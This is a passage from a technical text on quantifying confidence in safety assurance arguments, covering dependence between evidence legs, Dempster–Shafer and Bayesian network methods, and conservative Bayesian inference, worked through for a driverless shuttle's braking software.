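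The multiplication causes this, because it gives the parent claim no credit when the sideclaim is false. That makes sense for a condition such as "the code matches the braking model", without which the proof doesn't apply to the real shuttle. But the software tests don't depend on the static analysis being independent of them, so if independence fails, the assessor loses the benefit of the second leg but still has the first.

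A mixture of the two cases reflects this. The calculation is the author's own and not part of Bloomfield and Rushby's method. It uses 99.5% for the 90% of cases in which independence holds, and falls back to 95% for the rest:

0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.9905

The confidence is about 99.05%. The remaining doubt of 0.95% is nearly twice what it would be under full independence, but only about a fifth of the doubt from testing alone. By Bloomfield and Rushby's formula, adding the static analysis helps only if the assessor is more than 95.5% sure of independence, whereas in the mixture it never lowers the confidence.

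The mixture assumes that testing is just as trustworthy when independence fails, but a flaw that affects both legs often makes each of them less trustworthy. At worst, the entire 5% doubt about testing falls within the 10% of cases where independence fails. Testing then misleads in half of those cases, and if static analysis always misleads with it, the combined confidence drops back to 95%. An assessor could therefore report 95% as the guaranteed value and 99.05% as an estimate that depends on a stated assumption.

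### Separate regions and successive steps

Some subclaims divide the intended use between them. For these, Bloomfield and Rushby weight the confidence in each part by its share of the risk. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone, and 10% from everything else. With confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted sum is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.905

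Multiplying by 99% confidence that the three parts cover everything gives 89.6%.

The weighted sum is the probability that the claim holds in a part picked at random according to the weights. This suits a question about a single demand, such as whether the next obstacle will appear in conditions that the shuttle can handle, but not the claim that every hazard is under control. That claim can't be more probable than its weakest part, which has a probability of 80%, and the sum of doubts allows it to be as low as 65%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the weighted sum for arguments divided by hazard, where the parent claim usually covers every hazard, so their figure will often be too high. For example, with 10% doubt about dry roads and 10% about wet ones, the weighted sum gives 90% confidence, the highest value that the bounds allow.

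Other subclaims follow each other in time. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. Monitoring must detect every novel cyberattack within a day (48% confidence), staff must revise the safety case within five days of the detection (81%), and they must take the system offline within a day of finding that the top-level claim no longer holds (56%). The doubts add up to 115%, so adding them guarantees no confidence in the claim. Multiplying the confidences gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each later subclaim assumes the earlier ones succeeded. The product is then exact by the chain rule of probability and doesn't require independence.

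### A fraction for the shared doubt

Between full independence and the worst case, an assessor can try to estimate how much of the doubt the legs share. Reliability engineers do this for redundant hardware with a common-cause fraction, also called a beta factor, which is the share of a failure probability attributed to causes that strike all the redundant items at once. Applied to two legs, a fraction β of the smaller doubt *d*ₛ comes from causes that make both mislead, and the rest is independent of what remains of the larger doubt *d*ₗ:

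$$P(\text{both mislead}) \approx \beta d_s + (1-\beta)\,d_s\,(d_l-\beta d_s)$$

With doubts of 5% and 10%, and a fifth of the smaller one shared, the shared part is 1%. That leaves 4% for testing and 9% for static analysis:

0.01 + 0.04 × 0.09 = 0.0136

The joint doubt is about 1.4%, compared with 0.5% under independence. It would be 0.9% if the fraction were a tenth, 2.7% if it were a half, and 5%, the Fréchet limit, if it were one.

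Nearly three quarters of the 1.4% comes from the shared part. Halving the total doubt about static analysis without reducing the shared part would lower the joint doubt to 1.2%. Halving the shared part instead would lower it to 0.9%, although the doubt about each leg would fall by only half a percentage point.

In hardware, such fractions come from failure records. For example, an analyst at a plant with hundreds of paired pumps can count how many of the recorded breakdowns disabled both pumps of a pair. Where there are few records, the safety standard IEC 61508 offers a checklist for estimating the fraction from features such as physical separation and diverse design. There are no comparable records for evidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016) observe in a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, that industry surveys provide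 baseline reliability figures for components, but that similar data on safety techniques are not generally available.

Such data would be hard to collect. A misleading proof, unlike a broken pump, can go undetected for as long as the system is in service. Pumps of the same model are also alike, whereas the proof and tests for a shuttle have little in common with those for a reactor. A fraction of one fifth for the shuttle's evidence would be a guess, even if it came from a hardware handbook.

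The formula is more useful for finding the largest β that still gives the required confidence. If the operator needs 99% confidence and the doubts are again 5% and 10%, the legs can share at most about 12% of the smaller doubt. The assessor then has to defend only the judgement that the shared part is below 12%, which is easier than defending an exact value. For the shuttle, where both doubts are 10%, β would have to be zero, because full independence gives exactly 99%.

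Hobbs and colleagues have a method for finding which shared causes would most reduce confidence in a safety case's top-level claim. Their work began when engineers discovered, after a safety case had been issued, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. The fault affected several branches of the argument, but the tree-shaped diagram showed no connection between them. Hobbs and colleagues therefore label each item of evidence with the people who produced and approved it, the equipment they used and the dates. A program then lowers the confidence in every item that carries a given label and recalculates confidence in the top-level claim.

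They tried this on a safety case for a train control system with 42 items of evidence. The program flagged a 29-page report that one reviewer had approved within three hours of submission. The same reviewer had approved almost all the verification reports, and casting doubt on those approvals cut the top-level confidence by about two thirds. That reviewer's work deserves a second look, though the result doesn't show that the reviewer did anything wrong. The shuttle's assessor could test the sensor model in the same way.

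### Dempster–Shafer theory

All of these rules treat confidence as a single number. An assessor with 50% confidence may have conflicting evidence or hardly any evidence, and the number doesn't distinguish the two. Dempster–Shafer theory, an extension of probability theory, splits belief into three parts that add up to one: belief that the evidence is sufficient for the claim (*S*), belief that it is insufficient (*I*), and belief left uncommitted because the assessor doesn't know (*U*).

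To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their parts in every pairing. It discards the pairings that contradict each other and rescales the rest. For belief in sufficiency this gives

$$m(S)=\frac{m_1(S)\,m_2(S)+m_1(S)\,m_2(U)+m_1(U)\,m_2(S)}{1-m_1(S)\,m_2(I)-m_1(I)\,m_2(S)}$$

Graydon and Holloway reproduce an example in which a fault tree analysis, a study of how component failures could lead to an accident, has the values 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for *S*, *I* and *U*. A set of test results has 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The numerator is 0.35 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.66. The contradictory pairings total 0.19, so the combined belief is 0.66/(1 − 0.19), or 0.815, which is higher than either source gives alone.

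The multiplication is valid only if the sources are independent. Combining the test results with a copy of themselves, for example, raises belief from 0.50 to 0.69, although the assessor has learned nothing. When neither source contains evidence against the claim, Dempster's rule multiplies the doubts, so the 95% and 90% confidence in the unreachable-code example again give 99.5%. Switching to this rule therefore does not help an assessor who avoids multiplying doubts because the legs share a cause.

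Rescaling can also hide a disagreement. Graydon and Holloway add an operational record that counts strongly against the claim, with 0.05 for it, 0.90 against it and 0.05 for "don't know". About 74% of the combined weight is contradictory, and the rule discards it. Belief in the claim falls to 0.33, as it should, but the "don't know" part shrinks to just over 1%. An assessor would normally want to know why the sources disagree so sharply before claiming so little uncertainty.

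Herd and colleagues use subjective logic, a related method that divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It combines independent sources by cumulative fusion and dependent ones by averaging fusion. If the assessor enters 95% and 90% as belief and the rest as uncertainty, cumulative fusion gives 96.6% and averaging fusion gives 93.3%, which is again below the 95% from testing alone. Real legs usually lie between independent and fully dependent, which neither rule represents. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption often fails in practice, for instance when several metrics come from one dataset or AI model. They leave a systematic treatment of dependence to future work.

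### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found counterexamples to nine. They could not test the other three in the same way, because the published examples were missing or unsuitable.

Their most troubling counterexample concerns a method that averages over hazards. A system has 21 hazards, and formal verification supports the claim that engineers have eliminated 20 of them. The premises entered into the theorem prover for one hazard then turn out to be wrong, so belief that this hazard has been eliminated drops from 80% to 5%. Belief in the safety of the whole system falls only from 80.1% to 76.5%, because the good evidence about the other hazards masks the missing proof.

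The result can also depend on how the analyst counts hazards. Graydon and Holloway merge 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or its evidence. They report that belief in safety drops to 7.9%, but this figure seems to come from dividing by 21 when only three hazards remain. The method's formula gives 55.5%, which is still 21 percentage points lower than before the merge.

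Methods that multiply confidence can err in the opposite direction. One such method turned high or very high confidence about most of 20 hazards, and certainty about the rest, into very low confidence in the system. Graydon and Holloway find this implausible, but multiplying is correct if the claim covers every hazard and the doubts are independent. With 5% doubt about each of 20 hazards, the chance that all are under control is only 36%. If the doubts largely overlap, perhaps because one team handled every hazard in the same way, the chance could be as high as 95%. The problem is assuming independence without support, and reporting only the 36% hides how wide the range is.

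A third counterexample uses a Bayesian network. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the network gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence in the list to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.4%, which is too high when there is almost no confidence in the hazard list.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 checks an argument's logic before anyone calculates a number. A subclaim with 5% confidence would fail that check, and work would stop until someone had repaired the argument. They call the counterexample about counting hazards contrived, because an argument normally divides into natural parts. They add that dividing a test campaign into ten would leave less confidence in each part, so the average would not change much. For the incomplete hazard list, their method multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument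 by confidence in the list. If confidence in the rest is 90%, the result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and about 0.1% when it is 0.1%.

The logic check catches the faulty proof but not a subclaim that is only weak. Suppose we have 99% confidence that each of 20 hazards is under control, and 70% confidence for one more. An equally weighted average gives 97.6%, yet confidence that all 21 are under control can't exceed 70%, and the sum of doubts guarantees only 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to draw attention to weak subclaims. They can if the assessor reads them one by one, but the overall figure hides the weak subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby also give no minimum confidence for passing the check, and the AI example they recalculate includes a subclaim at 48%.

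Their reply about counting works for tests but not for hazards. An assessor who is 95% confident that a broad hazard is under control must be at least 95% confident about each part of it, so dividing the hazard does not lower confidence in its parts. A better answer is to weight each hazard by its risk, so that ten parts of a hazard share its original weight and the total stays the same. Graydon and Holloway were themselves suspicious of the equal weights in the published examples.

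Giving the argument no credit if the hazard list is incomplete is a sensible precaution, because the argument gives no reason to believe that the missing hazards are under control. But the same multiplication produced the odd 89.5% in the unreachable-code example, so the assessor has to decide for each sideclaim whether the evidence would be worthless if that sideclaim were false.

None of this answers Graydon and Holloway's broader objection that nobody has shown the calculated numbers to be accurate. They found only two empirical assessments. In one, 31 students judged simple arguments, and the method's results differed from their judgements by roughly one step on a verbal scale, about as much as the students' own repeated judgements varied. But the researchers had tuned the method on the same data, and the students may have been wrong. In the other, a survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed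 that a method would make assessments more accurate, but this is only evidence of their opinions. Graydon and Holloway want to see whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby offer no such data, but they claim less for the numbers than some earlier proposals did. They use the numbers to supplement the logical review, compare arguments and decide where more work would help, which is reasonable for the shuttle too. The operator can check a range, or the largest common-cause fraction at which a decision still holds. A single total of 97.6% could lead the operator to accept a system with one badly supported hazard.

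Another objection is the effort these methods require. Graydon and Holloway found no evidence that they could scale to large arguments. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) have since estimated that a case with about 350 claims and items of evidence would take 14 hours with a Bayesian network and 26 hours with a Dempster–Shafer method. These totals assume five minutes to judge each item of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how subclaims combine, figures they chose by intuition. Thirty seconds is far too short to find out whether two legs share a sensor model, so treating dependence properly could take much longer.

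Some engineers count defeaters (reasons for doubt) instead of using probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one such measure, in which "17 out of 20" means that the team has resolved 17 of the 20 defeaters on its list. This method requires no assumption about independence, but it gives a trivial defeater the same weight as one that would undermine both the proof and the tests.

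### Choosing a rule

The table applies each rule to doubts of 5% and 10%. An assessor who can name a shared cause and estimate its effects can also model it with a Bayesian network.

| Situation | Rule | Resulting doubt |
|---|---|---|
| All subclaims must hold, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At most 15% |
| All subclaims must hold and are independent | Multiply the confidences | 14.5% |
| Each subclaim takes the earlier ones for granted | Multiply the confidences; independence not needed | 14.5% |
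| The evidence is worthless unless a condition holds (5% doubt about the evidence, 10% about the condition) | Multiply by the confidence in the condition | 14.5% |
| The question concerns one demand, which may fall in either of two equally likely regions | Weight each doubt by its region's share | 7.5% |
| Legs support the same claim, dependence unknown | Take the smallest doubt | At most 5% |
| Legs support the same claim and share a fifth of the smaller doubt | Use a common-cause fraction, and try several values | 1.4% |
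| Legs support the same claim, with 90% confidence that they are independent | Mix the independent result with the smallest doubt | 0.95%, but possibly up to 5% |
| Legs support the same claim, with independence well justified | Multiply the doubts | 0.5% |

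## Modelling a shared doubt between a proof and a test

A common-cause fraction reduces everything that two legs share to one guessed number. The shuttle's assessor knows something more specific, that the specification behind the proof and the oracle behind the tests both come from the same written requirement. Littlewood and Wright modelled this with a Bayesian network, in which arrows show which quantities directly affect which others. They examined how much confidence a proof adds to a run of failure-free tests when a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle more likely. The added confidence depended heavily on that link, and in some cases a successful proof or test lowered confidence in the claim.

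### The network

| Quantity | Possible values | Directly affected by |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Right or wrong | Nothing else in the network |
| Oracle | Right or wrong | Specification |
| Pfd | Anything from 0 to 1 | Specification |
| Verification result | The proof succeeds or fails | Specification and pfd |
| Test result | No failures, or at least one | Oracle and pfd |

A specification is right if it captures what the system really has to do. The arrow from specification to oracle represents the risk that a mistake in one also appears in the other. To use the network, the assessor first writes down how likely each combination of right and wrong is, before seeing any results. One of Littlewood and Wright's examples is:

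| | Oracle right | Oracle wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification right** | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| **Specification wrong** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |

If the proof and the test were independent, the chance that both are wrong would be 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.04, but here it is 0.10. An assessor who states only "20% doubt about each" leaves out this dependence.

Suppose the proof succeeds and the tests produce no failures. With *Z* for the specification, *O* for the oracle, *V* for the successful proof and *T* for the failure-free tests, the probability of each possible pfd *s* is proportional to

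$$\sum_{Z} P(V\mid s,Z)\,P(s\mid Z)\sum_{O}P(T\mid s,O)\,P(Z,O)$$

For each of the four combinations in the table, this multiplies the combination's probability by the chance of that pfd and the chances of the two good results, then adds the four products. Dividing each sum by the total over all values of *s* turns it into a probability.

Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assumed that if the specification is wrong, the proof always succeeds, however bad the system is, and that a wrong oracle records every test as a pass. They also required a high probability of failure on demand (pfd) to be more likely when the specification is wrong. Even when the specification is right, the proof can fail for a perfect system (one with a pfd of zero) or succeed for an imperfect one. The assessor has to assign a probability to each of these errors and to the system being perfect, and describe how the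 pfd might be distributed if the system is imperfect.

### A case worked by hand

In the simplest case, the proof makes no errors when the specification is right. The assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. A system built to a right specification has a 50% chance of being perfect, and one built to a wrong specification has a 20% chance. If the system is imperfect, its pfd averages 0.001, the limit in the claim, and has a 36.8% chance of exceeding that limit. The system passes 4,602 tests, the same number as the shuttle.

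If the specification is right, only perfect systems pass the proof, and the probability of a right specification and a perfect system is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. If the specification is wrong, every system passes. The probability of a wrong specification and a perfect system is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, and the probability of a wrong specification and an imperfect system is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. All the remaining danger comes from this last case, and only the tests can reduce it.

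Suppose the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong. An imperfect system then has a 17.8% chance of passing all the tests, and one that does has only a 0.37% chance of a pfd above 0.001. The doubt about the claim is

$$\frac{0.16\times0.178\times0.0037}{0.44+0.16\times0.178}\approx0.00022$$

If instead the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, every imperfect system passes and the tests remove nothing:

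$$\frac{0.16\times0.368}{0.44+0.16}\approx0.098$$

The doubt is more than 400 times greater, although the assessor could have had 20% doubt about the specification and 20% about the oracle in both cases. The cases differ in whether the oracle's errors occur when the specification is right, in which case the proof makes them harmless, or when it is wrong. If they occur when it is wrong, the 4,602 test runs do not reduce the doubt left by the proof.

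### When the second leg helps

Results are less extreme in intermediate cases, such as the table with 0.10 in three of its cells. For that table, Littlewood and Wright gave the proof a 10% chance of each kind of error. The proof alone leaves 12% doubt, the tests alone 7.4%, and both together 6.2%. If the specification and oracle were independent, with the same 20% doubt about each, the formula would give 3.2% for both together. The dependence therefore nearly doubles the remaining doubt, and the proof adds little to the tests.

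Their best example of a helpful second leg starts from different beliefs:

| | Oracle right | Oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification right** | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| **Specification wrong** | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The proof and the tests each leave a doubt of 0.12 on their own. Together they leave 0.045, which is almost two thirds lower but still three times the 0.014 that an assessor would get by multiplying the two doubts.

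The example is more favourable than it looks because the specification and the oracle each tend to be sound where the other fails. In this table the oracle is right 71% of the time when the specification is wrong, but only 38% of the time when the specification is right. Littlewood and Wright give the covariance, their measure of dependence, as 0.075, but with these figures it is −0.075. If the covariance were positive and the total doubt about the specification and the oracle stayed the same, the combined doubt would be 0.091, a reduction of only about a quarter. Under independence it would be 0.069.

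A team might achieve such negative dependence by designing the tests around the specification's known weaknesses. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider this possible in theory, but note that engineers are rightly suspicious of similar claims about redundant software. The claim would be hard to defend for the shuttle, because its specification and oracle come from one document.

### Test results that are too good

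In another of Littlewood and Wright's cases, an expert starts with 99.6% confidence that a system's pfd is below 0.001. The system then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%.

The expert's prior beliefs explain why 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence in the claim. If the specification is right, the expert expects a pfd close to 0.0004, which is not far below the limit, so about seven of the tests should fail. If the specification and oracle are both right, a run with no failures has less than a 1% chance of happening, but with a wrong oracle it is certain. The expert's doubt about the oracle therefore rises from 0.6% to 47%. Because the expert also believes that the oracle and the specification tend to be wrong together, doubt about the specification rises from 0.4% to 33%. The expert thinks a wrong specification probably means a pfd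 of around a third, which is far above the limit.

Seven recorded failures would have left the same expert almost certain of the claim, because they would have matched the expected pfd and shown that the oracle can detect failures.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau et al., 2016) shows the same effect with far simpler models. In one, archaeologists find a Roman pot in Britain and want to know whether it was made there or in Italy. A laboratory test of the clay comes back positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of pots come from workshops whose methods contaminate the clay, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence in a British origin peaks at about 95% after five positive results in a row. After 20, it has fallen to about 62%, because an ordinary British pot should have tested negative a few times by then.

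Their model of police identity parades gives a similar result. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and 1% of parades are biased so that nine witnesses in ten pick the suspect regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise confidence in guilt to 95%. In both models, this happens because a rare hidden fault can make all the results agree. When only a few results agree, the ordinary reason is more likely, but as the run grows, the hidden fault becomes the better explanation.

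### A successful proof that lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also looked for cases in which each leg raises confidence by itself but the two together do worse than one. In the case they found, the system passes 10,006 tests:

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is below 0.001 |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof only | 96.6% |
| Failure-free tests only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

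Adding the proof to the tests raises the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. Littlewood and Wright attribute this to the tests, which make the expert slightly more suspicious of the oracle and therefore of the specification. In their figures, however, the proof seems to contribute more. The tests raise doubt about the specification only from 0.034% to 0.042%, and the successful proof then raises it to 3.7%.

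This expert is almost certain that the specification is right, but thinks that a system built to it has only a 1% chance of being perfect. Before any testing, the expert gives the proof less than a 1% chance of succeeding if the specification is right, because it would then almost never succeed for an imperfect system. If the specification is wrong, the proof is certain to succeed. Success is therefore more than 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong, so a successful proof turns even a very small initial doubt about the specification into a substantial one.

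Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful proof lowered confidence, although in one case the tests raised it by less than 0.01 percentage points. They proved that adding successful tests can't lower confidence in the stricter claim that the pfd is exactly zero, because a perfect system passes every test whether or not the oracle works.

### Whether real assessors should expect this

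Littlewood and Wright found the beliefs in these cases by numerical search, and they admit that some seem unlikely for a real expert to hold. Few engineers would be 99.97% sure of a specification and also 99% sure that the software built to it has faults.

But a milder reversal occurs with ordinary numbers. With 20% doubt about the specification, 20% about the oracle, and the same 10% error rates for the proof as before, Littlewood and Wright's graphs show that the proof slightly lowers confidence if the dependence is strong enough. Recalculating puts the turning point at about a 70% chance that the oracle is wrong when the specification is. If the oracle is always wrong in that case, adding the proof raises the doubt from 8.8% to 10.4%. Littlewood and Wright wondered whether such strong dependence was plausible. In a recent adaptation of the testing half of the network, Bloomfield and Rushby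 assume a 98% chance that the oracle is wrong if the specification is. They describe their numbers as "plucked from the air", so this shows only that experienced assessors find strong dependence natural enough to use in an example.

The pessimistic assumptions are a more serious problem. Confidence before a result is an average of the confidence that would follow each possible result, so a success can lower confidence only if a failure would raise it. An assessor can use this to judge whether a surprising answer makes sense. It does for the tests, since a few failures would show that the oracle works. The answer for the proof is much harder to accept, because the model assumes that proofs against wrong specifications never fail, which makes a failed proof certain evidence that the specification is right. In practice such proofs often fail, and engineers discover mistakes in specifications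 that way.

Work in the philosophy of science also suggests that the result depends on how a model represents an unreliable source. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* notes that in an influential earlier model, a long run of agreeing reports does not raise suspicion about the source, because the model includes neither systematic bias nor the random errors of reliable instruments. The paper's own model includes both and lets a biased instrument remain partly informative. In that model, more varied evidence can still be weaker, but in fewer cases than in earlier models. Gunn and colleagues similarly found that if their contaminated test still distinguished slightly between British and Italian pots, confidence would fall for a while and then recover as results accumulated.

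Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, compared pairs of positive reports about a hypothesis. The reports always supported the hypothesis more strongly when their sources' reliability was independent than when the two sources had to be reliable or unreliable together. Making the reports about different consequences of the hypothesis sometimes weakened the support, even when the sources were probably reliable. They call the preference for varied evidence an "exception-prone rule of thumb". For the shuttle, these results favour giving the oracle a separate origin over merely adding a different kind of test.

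The model optimistically assumes that the tests match the operational profile perfectly. It therefore leaves out doubt about the mix of demands, and any link between that doubt and doubt about the specification. It also treats the test runs as independent.

Littlewood and Wright show that this can happen, but they leave open how often it does in practice and whether real experts assessing real systems would hold beliefs that lead to it. They did not anticipate the surprising cases when they built the model, and they warn against trusting the output of a larger network that nobody has analysed in this way.

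### Trying the model on the shuttle

The assessor can use the network to find which beliefs affect the decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shuttle's specification is wrong, and a 5% chance that the oracle is wrong even if the specification is right. The other beliefs come from Littlewood and Wright's examples, including a 10% chance that the proof fails for a perfect system. The assessor then varies the chance that the oracle is wrong if the specification is wrong, and the chance that the proof succeeds for an imperfect shuttle when the specification is right. The second chance should be fairly high, because the shuttle's proof covers neither detection nor the running code.

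| Chance that the oracle is wrong if the specification is | Doubt from tests alone | Doubt with a strict proof (succeeds for 10% of imperfect shuttles) | Doubt with a loose proof (succeeds for 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.1% |

The strictness of the proof matters if the specification and the oracle fail independently, but hardly at all if they always fail together. If the operator requires 99% confidence, the chance in the left-hand column must be below about 12% with the strict proof and below about 2% with the loose one. Because the specification and the oracle share a requirement, it is not credible that the chance is below either figure, and making the proof stricter would not help. The developers would do better to change where the oracle comes from.

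The assessor should also vary the beliefs that seem unlikely to affect the result. The table uses Littlewood and Wright's figures, a 50% chance that the system is perfect if its specification is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Few people would give a driverless shuttle a 50% chance of never failing to stop. If the assessor lowers these chances to 5% and 2%, and assumes a 50% chance that the oracle is wrong when the specification is wrong, the tests alone leave 11.7% doubt, and adding the strict proof raises it to 16.5%.

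Before acting on that, the assessor should check how a failed proof would have changed the doubt. It would have lowered it to 8.4%, which makes little sense. The likely cause is the assumption that a proof always succeeds when the specification is wrong. If such a proof succeeds only half the time, the combined doubt is 12.0%, almost the same as for the tests alone. The assessor can reasonably conclude that the proof adds little support for this claim, but not that the developers should have left it out.

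Bloomfield and Littlewood's earlier formula is a simpler check that needs no network. If the tests leave a statistical doubt *a* when their assumptions hold, the specification has a doubt *p*, and both legs have false assumptions with probability *r*, then the doubt about the claim is at most

$$a(p-r)+r$$

In their example, tests alone give 81% confidence and a proof alone gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if the doubts about their assumptions are independent. For the shuttle, with *a* = 1%, *p* = 10% and *r* = 5%, the formula gives 5.05%. More tests could never bring this below 5%, because they reduce *a* but not *r*.

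The formula keeps *p* and *r* fixed once the results are known, so it can't account for results that look suspiciously good. In the network calculation that gave 16.5%, the chance that both the specification and the oracle are wrong also started at 5%, but the two successes raised it to 42%. The 5.05% is therefore a valid upper limit only if the assessor estimates the doubts after seeing the results.

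Writing down the expected number of failures before testing starts is a useful precaution. If the shuttle's developers privately expect a pfd of about 0.0004, they should expect about two failures in 4,602 demands. They would still see none about one time in six, so a run without failures would not be suspicious. A run of 17,921 demands without failures would be, and the next step should be to check the oracle, for instance by giving it recordings of runs in which the shuttle is known to have hit something. These should include obstacles that the written requirement may have left out, such as the person lying on the road. If the oracle marks the recordings as failures, the long run of passes regains much of its value.

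The specification should also be checked. Bloomfield and Rushby add to their network an assessment of whether tests derived from the specification would reveal its mistakes. They report that requiring a good result from this assessment before testing begins cuts the chance that an incorrect system passes its tests from 33% to 13%. The probability tables they print imply a smaller drop, from about 14% to 8%, but that is still a cut of nearly half. They recommend using simple formulas for most of an assurance case and drawing a network only where the subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways.

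## Adding test and field results to confidence gained from verification

The network in the previous section requires the assessor to state many beliefs, and some of the hardest to defend changed the result. The uniform prior behind the figure of 4,602 tests requires no judgement from the assessor, but it takes no account of the verification. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a compromise in which the assessor states only the one or two prior beliefs that the verification can justify, and the calculation gives the lowest confidence compatible with them.

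### The worst prior that fits the evidence

In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor names an engineering target ε that is stricter than the claimed bound *b*, and states a prior confidence θ that the pfd meets it. Infinitely many prior distributions agree with that statement. For a system that has passed *n* demands in a row, the lowest confidence comes from a prior with only two possible values. It puts θ on a pfd of exactly ε, and the remaining 1 − θ on a pfd just above *b*. Bayes' theorem then gives

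$$P(\text{pfd}\le b \mid n \text{ passes}) \ge \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

This prior is the worst because it makes the run of passes support the claim as little as possible. A system with a pfd of exactly ε is the least likely of those that meet the target to pass every test, while a pfd just above *b* gives a system that breaks the claim its best chance of passing. Any probability between ε and *b* would count in favour of the claim, so the worst prior puts none there.

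Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe priors that allow a pfd only two values as a critical reading of the evidence, distinct from the assessor's own beliefs. No assessor thinks a pfd is limited to two values, but the evidence does not exclude these priors, so a cautious decision should still hold under them.

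For the shuttle, suppose that verification justifies 90% confidence in a pfd below 0.0001, ten times stricter than the claim. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1, and 99% confidence needs 99 to 1, so the tests must multiply the odds by 11. Each pass multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and it takes 2,663 passes to reach 11. The uniform prior needed 4,602. The saving depends on how much confidence the assessor starts with:

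| Prior confidence in a pfd below 0.0001 | Passes needed for 99% confidence in 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1,834 |
| 90% | 2,663 |
| 50% | 5,103 |
| 10% | 7,543 |

When prior confidence is below about 61%, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires more tests than a uniform prior does. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworked the RAND calculation for driverless cars. RAND's figure was 275 million miles without a death. With CBI, an assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

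### Choosing the target and the prior confidence

The target has to be stricter than the claim. In the first section, the assessor was 90% confident, based on the proof, that the pfd was below 0.001, which is the claim itself. The worst prior then puts 90% probability on a pfd of 0.001 and 10% on one just above it. Tests can't distinguish the two, so confidence stays at 90% however many tests the shuttle passes. With a target of 0.0005, the shuttle needs 4,793 passes, more than with the uniform prior. Tightening the target from 0.0001 to 0.00001 reduces the number of passes needed by only about 240, and would be much harder to justify.

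Testing also cannot support a bound stricter than the target. If an assessor has stated only that the pfd is probably below 0.0001, even a million passes would give no reason under this method to believe that it is below 0.00005. Further prior beliefs help if the evidence supports them. If the assessor can also defend 97% prior confidence that the pfd is below 0.001, the number of passes needed falls from 2,663 to 1,300.

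The 90% figure is the weak point. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the proportion of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. The assessor should then lower the figure to allow for doubts about the records, which hardly anyone collects. Zhao and colleagues expect the strongest priors to come from simple safety subsystems that stop a vehicle without machine learning, because conventional verification works on those. The shuttle's proof covers neither detection nor the running code, so by itself it could not justify 90% confidence in 0.0001. The 90% is an assumption, and the assessor should check whether the decision would still hold if the figure were lower.

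Evidence must not count twice, either. If the simulator tests helped persuade the assessor of the 90%, only new passes can go into *n*.

### Adding the field record

With the same 90% prior, the 2,000 demands in the shuttle's field record give 98.2% confidence in the claim, compared with 86% from the uniform prior. The prior contributes more to the higher figure than the field record does. If staff log only half of the failures and only half of the demands involved release 2, confidence is still 93.4%, but the record has added only 3.4 percentage points. Reporting the confidence before and after the data would show readers how little the data contributed.

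Adding the simulated and real demands and entering 6,602 would be correct only if the shuttle had the same pfd in the simulator as on the road, and differences in sensor data are a good reason to doubt that. Passes from before a software change raise a similar problem, since the assessor needs some belief about whether the change made the shuttle worse.

A recorded failure makes high confidence much harder to reach. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the lowest pfd the assessor will allow instead of at the target, because an almost perfect shuttle would be the least likely to fail. If that pfd can be arbitrarily close to zero, one failure permanently reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore require a floor, a pfd that no real system could beat, since tyres and engines can fail even if the software never does. With a floor of one in a million, the shuttle would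 need about 9,300 demands with a single failure among them to reach 99% confidence, compared with about 6,600 under the uniform prior. Verification therefore greatly reduces the testing CBI requires when there are no failures, but this benefit disappears after one failure.

### A worst case for one question only

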